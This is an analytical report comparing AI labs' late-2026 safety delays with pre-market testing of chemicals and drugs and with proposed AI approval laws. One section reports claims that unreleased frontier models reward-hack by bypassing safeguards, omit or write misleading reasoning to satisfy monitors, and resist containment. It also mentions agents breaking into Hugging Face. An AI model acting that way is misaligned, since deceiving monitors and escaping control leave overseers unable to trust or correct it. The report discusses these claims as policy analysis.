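It is less clear what OpenAI gained. The GPT-6.2 models mostly matched GPT-6 Astra in tests of behaviour, so the delay seems to have restored roughly the earlier standard of behaviour in more capable models, without improving on it overall. Measuring what the delay achieved would require comparing the new models with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released publicly.

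### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November led to contradictory headlines because it described several delays. CyberScoop, for example, applied the six-week delay to a model's public release. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, that delay applies to the start of pre-training for the next model. The pause in general releases is separate and has no fixed end.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated purpose |
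|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and protect the weights from theft |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To bring the classifiers up to the standard that more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
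| Use of new frontier models in research to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To slow the process by which AI improves AI |

Only the classifiers and the internal testing concern known shortcomings in particular safeguards. The training delay was proactive, and the reasoning behind it resembles that of a September essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

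Anthropic says it is using the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some senior leaders, to safety and security projects, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether major changes to its algorithms would make models harder to monitor.

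Reassigning 100 people is a more convincing sign of commitment than delaying a release, because those people would otherwise have been making the models more capable. Nobody can yet tell how much safer the next model will be as a result. The 18,000 repairs could include many trivial ones, and their number doesn't show how many problems remain.

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they never saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. The blog accepts that the delay is probably real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing commercial products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

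The announcement didn't frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches draws only a weak conclusion from the rise, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Delaying a training run may not slow progress much. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

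The same group estimates that a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid automated progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. The longer estimates also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

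His estimates concern when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but Anthropic says it wanted time to secure its weights and improve alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 more people could help with both even if it barely changes that date, though it would help more if progress were slower. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, capabilities advance about as far in six weeks as they used to in twelve.

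### Risk before release

Delaying public release does not prevent harm that occurs before it. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as the developer has trained the model. The model can act on outside computers while staff are testing or using it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Researchers can also use the model to build a more capable successor before anyone understands the first. Amodei's other measures are aimed at these earlier stages.

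This has become urgent because the strongest models are now unreleased. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. These people say that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released, and that researchers have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

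Mills describes two causes. More capable models are better at reward hacking, which can include bypassing their safeguards, and developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes omit their reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. If so, examining a model for longer in the same way may only produce more false reassurance.

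The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check how common these behaviours are. The companies' public statements support part of the account. OpenAI says that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic says that its responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of a model. But as Exame points out, both companies have confirmed only specific safety measures, and neither has announced a general halt to releases.

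One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which outsiders would get limited products for business, science and mathematics, but not the models' full abilities. Part of this already happens, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library say they have formally verified the proof.

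Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so the public can have the result without trusting the model that produced it. Medical advice or a large piece of software is much harder to check, so the public would have to rely on the company's judgement or do without it.

Keeping a model inside the company also means that fewer people might notice something wrong with it, because the public can't use it and outside researchers can study it only if the company invites them. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profit before safety. Executives face much the same temptation with an internal model, because it can speed up the company's research even if it never goes on sale.

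The remaining option is to not train the next model. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained how he would find out.

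## The record of pre-market testing for chemicals and drugs

Drugs and industrial chemicals have the longest record of examination before sale, and governments have tried three main designs for it. Under notification, a maker tells an authority about a new product and may sell it unless the authority objects. Under a data duty, the maker must first supply test results but does not need approval. Under approval regulation, the maker may sell the product only after an authority has examined the required tests and given permission.

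### Notification in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, including solvents and the ingredients of paints and plastics. Drugs, food and pesticides have their own laws. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical and its intended uses, how much the company expects to make, who may be exposed, and any test results the company already has.

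The company doesn't have to run any tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and may take over a year. A company must also hand over any results it has, so one that runs no tests has no bad results to report.

EPA screens each notice by estimating the chemical's toxicity and people's likely exposure to it. Staff then meet to decide whether to drop the case, study it further or move towards restrictions. According to GAO, only about 20% of notices went on to a full review. From 1979 to 1992, the agency reviewed more than 21,500 notices and acted against possible risks from over 1,800 of the chemicals, or about 8% (EPA, 1993).

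Under the original law, a company could start production if the 90 days passed without an objection. It could also make far more of the chemical than it had forecast, or sell it for other uses, unless EPA had issued a rule requiring a new notice. A chemical that was safe enough in one factory could therefore end up in thousands of homes without another review.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

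Without test results, EPA relies on structure-activity prediction, which estimates a chemical's hazards from tests of similar chemicals. Its scientists look for closely related chemicals, consider what the body might turn the new one into, apply statistical formulas where they have them, and use their judgement to combine the findings.

The formulas work best where the biology is simple. For many organic chemicals, let $C$ be the concentration that kills half the fish in a test, and let $K$ measure how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Then

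$$\log\frac{1}{C} \approx a\,\log K + b,$$

where researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to tested chemicals. Oily substances pass easily into a fish's tissues, so they are toxic at lower concentrations. A chemical that reacts with a particular molecule in the body can be much more toxic than the line predicts.

In the early 1990s, EPA and the European Community tested EPA's predictions about new chemicals. European law already required test results for new chemicals, and 107 companies agreed to share theirs. In 1991 the Europeans sent EPA the identities of 144 chemicals, with little more than their physical form, melting point and use. EPA delivered its predictions in March 1992 and received the test results the next month.

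EPA reports that predictions of toxicity agreed with the tests for 82% of the chemicals for fish and 71% for water fleas. The human health results, which EPA reports separately for each hazard, look good only when harmful and harmless chemicals are counted together.

| Hazard | Predictions that agreed with tests | Chemicals classified as hazardous | Hazardous chemicals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by one swallowed dose | 85% | 21 | 18 |
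| Skin irritation or burns | 82% | 18 | 8 |
| Eye irritation or damage | 78% | 26 | 10 |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 28 | 19 |
| Harm from repeated doses | 57% | 8 | 6 |

In the last row, "missed" means that EPA's rating was at least one full level too low.

Agreement can be high while most hazards go unnoticed, because most of the chemicals were harmless. If a share $\pi$ of chemicals is hazardous, and the predictions catch a share $s$ of those and correctly clear a share $c$ of the rest, then

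$$\text{agreement} = \pi s + (1-\pi)c .$$

For skin allergy, $\pi$ was 20%, $s$ was 32% and $c$ was 96%, so the predictions were right 84% of the time. Calling every chemical harmless would have been right 80% of the time. EPA's warnings were still informative, since 9 of the 13 chemicals it flagged did cause allergies. A clean prediction was much less informative, because it lowered the chance that a chemical caused allergies only from 20% to 15%.

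This is a little unfair to EPA, which did not normally predict allergies, irritation or single-dose poisoning but did so for the study. When its experts made no comment, the study counted that as a prediction of no harm. Many of the poisons EPA missed were weak, though two were strong enough for the European label "Toxic if swallowed". The sample included few polymers and more pesticides and drug ingredients than EPA usually saw.

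Harm from repeated doses is a better test because EPA routinely predicted it. Of the 100 chemicals EPA rated of low concern, 38 warranted more concern after animal tests, including 15 that warranted moderate concern or higher. EPA told GAO in 2005 that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. In the joint study, that was true for fish, but predictions of health effects missed hazards more often than they raised false alarms. Missed hazards matter because a chemical that looks harmless at the first screening usually gets no further review.

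The tests had faults too. On mutagenicity, the tendency to cause genetic mutations, predictions and tests agreed for 87% of chemicals. EPA argued that 12 of its predictions that looked like false alarms were correct, because the laboratories had used tests known to be insensitive to those kinds of chemical. If so, agreement was about 94%. Nobody had run the more sensitive tests, so the study could not show whether EPA was right.

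For 66 of the chemicals, EPA's scientists also raised concerns that the standard European tests could not check, mainly about possible cancer, nerve damage and harm to unborn children. European officials found this worrying and, according to EPA, recommended considering additional tests for these effects. Prediction can cover a wider range of hazards than a fixed set of tests, though less reliably. The limited indirect evidence of its accuracy was not encouraging. EPA had predicted nerve damage for only two of the six chemicals that showed signs of it in the general tests.

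Later checks were piecemeal. GAO describes a 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, which found that the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth.

### The 2016 reform

Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA has had to make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. A company can no longer start because the 90-day deadline has passed. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) notes that EPA typically met that deadline less than 10% of the time.

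Manufacturers complain about the restrictions as well as the delays. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition, said that vague wording in the law leads EPA to find that the vast majority of new chemicals may pose an unreasonable risk. He said the agency restricts even biodegradable substances on its own list of safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the programme under President Biden, welcomed parts of a draft bill to speed up reviews but warned that other parts could stop EPA from getting the data it needs. She also said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

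A draft bill from Senate Republicans would reduce the evidence manufacturers need and exempt some chemicals made in small volumes, according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

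It is hard to judge from this dispute whether the reform was worthwhile. A company can say exactly how many months it has waited, but nobody can count the injuries that a restriction prevents. If no injuries occur, the restriction may have prevented them or may have been unnecessary.

### Europe's duty to supply data

From 1981, European countries required companies to test a new chemical before selling more than one tonne of it a year. The company sent a standard "base set" of results to one national authority and could start selling 45 days after the authority received a complete file. The company had to do more tests once sales reached 100 tonnes a year, and further tests at 1,000 tonnes.

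After the joint study, the Europeans still did not let companies replace the base set with predictions. According to EPA, their reasons were partly administrative. Twelve countries applied the rules separately, so they needed methods that would give the same answer everywhere, but EPA's methods depended on a skilled team with years of shared experience. European rules also sorted chemicals into danger categories by exact doses, and the predictions were rarely that exact. The predictions were also for pure substances, while people are exposed to the impurities in a product too.

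The system exempted the more than 100,000 chemicals already on sale before September 1981. Danish EPA (2001) estimated that there were few or no test results for about 90% of all chemical substances. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of paying to test new and possibly safer ones.

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007 and cites the precautionary principle as its basis, closed much of this gap. It applies to both old and new substances, under a rule often summed up as "no data, no market".

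1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year collects data on its properties, sharing the work and the cost with other companies that sell the same substance.
2. The amount of data rises at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely.
3. The company sends the file to the European Chemicals Agency, which checks that it is complete.
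4. Once the substance is registered, the company may sell it. The agency later examines a share of the files in depth and can demand more tests.

Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old substances, and they have registered more than 20,000 substances in all. The agency first checks that a registration is complete, so registration does not mean that an official has found the substance safe. When the agency has looked more closely, it has often found important information missing. Companies may also fill gaps with structure-activity predictions and results from similar chemicals, partly to reduce animal testing. REACH shifts the burden of missing information from the public to the seller, but it still relies heavily on the seller's own evidence.

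### Old chemicals and PFAS

The American law had the same gap. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on selling them. EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and expose many people or much of the environment. This meant it often needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more. GAO reports that by 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

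Restricting an old chemical was even harder. EPA had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give enough protection and justify it with substantial evidence. In almost 18 years it regulated only nine chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*. In 1991 a court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer. The 2016 reform made it easier for EPA to order tests and dropped the "least burdensome" requirement.

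PFAS are an example of the harm this gap could allow. They are a large family of fluorine-based chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and many of them hardly break down in nature. DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in the early 1950s. PFOA was therefore already on the market in 1976 and never went through a review of new chemicals.

DuPont had evidence about PFOA that the public lacked. In the early 1960s, its researchers linked related substances to enlarged livers in animals. In 1981 the company learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and within a few years it had found the chemical in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. The law required companies to report information pointing to a substantial risk. The EPA accused DuPont of failing to do so, and in 2005 the company settled for $16.5 million without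 admitting liability.

Most of what the public knows about PFOA in people comes from a lawsuit by residents near the plant. The settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people. By 2012, about 60 years after production began, the scientists in charge had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

More testing before sale might have revealed the liver damage in animals, but it would have shown little about the water supply decades later. Independent testing and a stricter duty to disclose would have helped, because for some of those years the people who had the results kept them to themselves.

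### How drug approval developed

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

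Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. This was closer to notification than to approval, because a company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

The rule came close to failing with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe malformations in babies. Thalidomide had affected more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had given out samples for what it called research.

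Frances Kelsey of the FDA spared American families by delaying thalidomide long enough for other countries to discover that it harmed unborn children. She was worried about the quality of the data and reports of nerve damage, and no test she had asked for revealed the danger to unborn children. The case is therefore not quite the triumph of pre-market testing that people often describe.

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set period. That year Congress began requiring the agency's approval before sale, and companies had to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. New drugs now usually go through several stages of testing before approval.

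| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | Is it safe enough to try in people? |
| Phase 1 trial | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? |
| Phase 3 trial | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms, compared with a placebo or another treatment? |
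| FDA review | None | Does the evidence justify approval? |
| Monitoring after approval | Everyone who takes it | What did the trials miss? |

In phase 3 the company normally assigns patients at random to the new drug or the alternative, so that a difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. By common estimates, roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Many fail because they don't work and some because they turn out to be harmful, so the trials stop many bad products even if they miss others.

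### What trials miss

In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study of all 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. They looked for serious safety events in the following years, and Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) gives the results. About a third of the drugs (32%) had at least one. There were 123 events in all:

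- 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 FDA safety communications to doctors or the public
- 3 withdrawals from the market

The typical drug with a problem had been on sale for 4.2 years before the first event.

A third is a high rate of unexpected risks, but it doesn't mean the FDA should have rejected a third of the drugs. Only three of the 222, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons. For the others with newly found risks, the FDA judged that doctors could keep prescribing the drug if they knew about the risk. Most patients had received a useful medicine with incomplete information about its possible harms.

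Trials miss these risks partly because they are small and short. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including a case, and doctors might well attribute that case to chance. When half a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases.

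A side effect is also hard to notice when it is a common illness. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so no individual case looked suspicious. A team led by David Graham of the FDA later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

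Hurried reviews may miss more safety problems. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that Downing and colleagues found higher rates of safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline or through accelerated approval, which accepts early signs of benefit for serious diseases. This doesn't prove that haste caused the difference, because difficult applications may take reviewers up to the deadline and drugs for serious diseases may be more dangerous.

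Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. That is about twice Downing's figure, but it includes ordinary additions to the label, which Downing's team left out. The total falls to at most 12 drugs (23%) if it counts only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, though researchers had followed some of the drugs for less time.

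New risks keep appearing for decades after drugs go on sale. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. No trial that a company could reasonably finish before selling a drug would have caught those risks.

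### What waiting costs patients

Patients can also die because a good drug arrives late. In the 1970s the American pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached British patients years before American ones. People still quote his estimate that one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Similar drugs without these effects did save many lives after heart attacks. Wardell was therefore right that delay could be deadly, but the delay of practolol also spared Americans serious harm.

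The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had reduced the supply of medicines as well as delaying them, since the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after 1962. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. Some of the missing drugs were also ineffective ones that Congress had meant to keep out.

Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved patients up to about 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, so it somewhat overstates the net benefit of faster review. Even so,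 it suggests that much of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff and did little to make drugs safer.

Regulators have a personal reason to err towards delay, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and Congress may hold hearings about them. People who die before a good drug arrives seldom know that it could have saved them. AIDS was an exception. Patients in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs existed, and they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency then created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

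### Measuring a risk and deciding to accept it

By the early 1980s, critics often accused American agencies of adjusting their science to suit their politics. Congress asked for advice, and the National Academy of Sciences responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book after its cover. It divides risk assessment into four steps, illustrated below with a hypothetical solvent.

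1. **Hazard identification** asks whether the solvent can cause harm at all. Suppose that rats exposed to it develop liver tumours.
2. **Dose-response assessment** asks how the harm depends on the dose. Suppose that each microgram per kilogram of body weight per day adds 2 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.
3. **Exposure assessment** asks how much people take in. Suppose that 50,000 people live near a factory and each takes in 5 micrograms per kilogram a day.
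4. **Risk characterisation** combines the answers. Each person's added risk is $5 \times 2/100{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, so the solvent will cause about five extra cancers among the 50,000 people over their lifetimes.

Deciding whether five cancers are too many requires more than the four steps. It depends on what the solvent is good for, what it would cost to replace, and whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. The Red Book calls this decision risk management, and the National Academies explain that it requires value judgements about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable. A cancer patient may accept a drug whose side effects would be intolerable in a headache pill, without disputing the measurements of those side effects.

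Separating risk assessment from risk management makes it harder to present a preference as a finding. An official who wants to allow the solvent has to say that its benefits justify five cancers, and cannot quietly choose a lower estimate. The separation also helps identify which step people disagree about. EPA's critics in the joint study disputed its hazard identification. If a company sells ten times as much of a chemical as it forecast, the exposure assessment no longer holds, even if every toxicity test was right. The dispute over drug lag was largely about risk management.

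The separation is not perfect, because measuring a risk also takes judgement. Nobody can observe an added risk of 1 in 10,000 in a few hundred rats, so scientists give the animals high doses and extrapolate down to the low doses that people receive. If they assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, they estimate that the solvent causes five cancers. If they assume that the body can handle small amounts harmlessly, the estimate may be zero. The data often fit both assumptions. The Red Book therefore recommended that agencies write down in advance which assumption they would use when the evidence did not settle the question. It advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors who never spoke to the decision-makers might answer questions that were irrelevant to the decision.

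## Where the comparison with chemicals and drugs holds and where it fails

People compare AI models with drugs and chemicals for different reasons. Some want a regulator to approve each model before sale. Others mainly want companies to produce evidence about their models, or worry about harms that could take decades to appear. An objection to one of these reasons may not apply to the others.

### What people want from the comparison

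Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before release, as drug companies do. He said that doing this for a drug costs about $1 billion and called such a process "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

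In November he told The Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* also quotes his argument that technology companies want to release first and face lawsuits later, as happened with thalidomide.

The thalidomide case supports Hinton's point that lawsuits come too late. It is weaker evidence for the tests he wants, because America largely escaped by waiting until other countries discovered the harm. If a company releases a model everywhere on the same day, no country can wait and learn from the others.

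The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar position in *Safe before sale* (2023) after interviewing 20 experts. The report compares general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers, and finds the models at least as complex and more novel. It recommends that regulators approve the models themselves before sale and separately approve high-risk uses, with developers bearing the burden of proof. The report also acknowledges that the cost could favour large companies and that the FDA mostly assesses products for narrow purposes.

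The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cares more about the information that approval produces. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Without that pressure, a company has little to gain from an expensive trial that may show its product is useless. The institute doesn't take a side on whether America needs a new AI agency. Many of the experts it consulted thought an FDA for AI was a bad idea, at least "in that exact form".

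Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, starts from Europe's chemical law, under which companies that register the same substance share test results and split the cost. In Dodds's thought experiment, makers of facial recognition or driverless cars would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share the data. After some years, others might be allowed to reuse the trained models, as they can copy a medicine whose patent has expired. Sharing would help when several companies' models have the same fault. But test results that show how to get past a model's safeguards could also help an attacker, which is seldom true of results from a skin irritation test.

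Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, focuses on slow harms. A person may notice when a hiring program rejects them outright, but if it ranks certain candidates slightly lower every time they apply, the damage builds up over a career and nobody can point to the decision that caused it. Bogen compares this with PFAS, whose makers had evidence of harm long before the public did. She also wants AI developers to separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it, as the Red Book recommended for chemicals. She argues that when a developer says a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer's choice of tests determined that conclusion in advance.

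### The rules in December 2026

The table compares the main Western rules with the three designs governments have used for chemicals and drugs: notification, a duty to supply data, and approval.

| Rule | What developers must do before release | Who can refuse | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For the most capable general-purpose models, notify the European Commission, run adversarial tests, and assess and reduce serious risks | Nobody in advance, though the Commission can later restrict or recall a model | Data duty |
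| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Nobody, though the state can seek fines for violations | Data duty, with tests of the developer's choosing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 | Meet broadly similar disclosure duties, modelled on California's | As in California | Data duty |
| US testing framework of August 2026 | Nothing, but they may let the government test a model's hacking ability | Nobody | Voluntary notification |

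None of these rules is approval regulation. The EU's is the most demanding. It requires developers to test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*.

California's SB 53 is an attempt to resolve what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators act early, they may write ineffective rules that are hard to change, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Two AI developers can both comply and publish results that nobody can compare, whereas European law requires chemical companies to supply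 a standard set of results, so officials can compare one solvent with another.

The federal testing framework, which President Trump ordered on 2 June and the White House completed by early August, is narrower still. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that it covers only cybersecurity and that developers can decline to take part.

In June, the American government used export controls to interrupt access to two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. Export law was not designed to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it included no set of tests for Anthropic to pass. The episode suggests that a country without an approval system may still block models, but less predictably than a country that has one.

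### What Congress may change

Several American proposals would let someone stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Its development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | It has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
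| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | It poses an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself, by barring release | It meets the bill's definition of superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the regulatory bills. As introduced on 23 July 2026, it would require independent audits, incident reports, risk management plans, and "model cards" that describe each model. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the duties would depend on the developer's size. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

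Anthropic's draft covers only threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine developers and warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent threat. The News International reports that developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and that Anthropic would be subject to the rules it has drafted.

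The superintelligence bill would go furthest, pausing advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Its definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, which current models arguably already have. Other proposals focus on testing and standards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal for NIST to lead model testing and Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposal for NIST to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents.

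Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show that its drug is safe to get it approved. In 1960 nobody could have shown that thalidomide posed an imminent threat to more than 50 Americans, but the FDA could keep it off the market because the company had not shown that it was safe.

This may change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, while Trump remains president. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, and she may proceed without her Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released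 the full text by the end of the month.

### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) gives the fullest account of how well drug-style approval would suit AI. They argue that the two parts of such approval, compulsory tests and a regulator's power to refuse it, strengthen each other.

A company that expects a demanding regulator runs more tests than it otherwise would and runs them the way the regulator wants. It also has reason to behave well after one product is approved, because it will need approval for the next. This incentive might be stronger for AI companies, which release new models every few months.

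Fines are a weaker threat than refusing approval, which would cost a company all its sales of the product. The AI Now Institute says that large technology companies treat fines as a budgeted expense. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, with ordinary penalties of up to $2 million a day. A company that only just qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than the maximum fine. One that earned 20 times as much could pay the fine and keep operating.

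Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs:

- The regulator can identify the product and recognise a new one.
- It knows which companies make such products.
- Scientists have tests for most of the ways a product could do harm.
- The regulator can see whether companies ran the required tests.
- Companies find it hard to develop or sell a product in secret.

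AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and the enormous computing power they use is hard to hide from data-centre owners. But cheaper methods could let more developers reach the same capabilities, and some may move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. They stress that their argument does not rule out approval, because new policies and better tests could supply the missing conditions.

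### A product that keeps changing

A drug company sells the same molecule for years, whereas AI developers and their customers keep altering models after release. With 20 optional tools, a customer could choose among $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. If every change required a new approval, the regulator could never keep up, but if no change did, companies could get approval for a harmless version and then sell a dangerous one.

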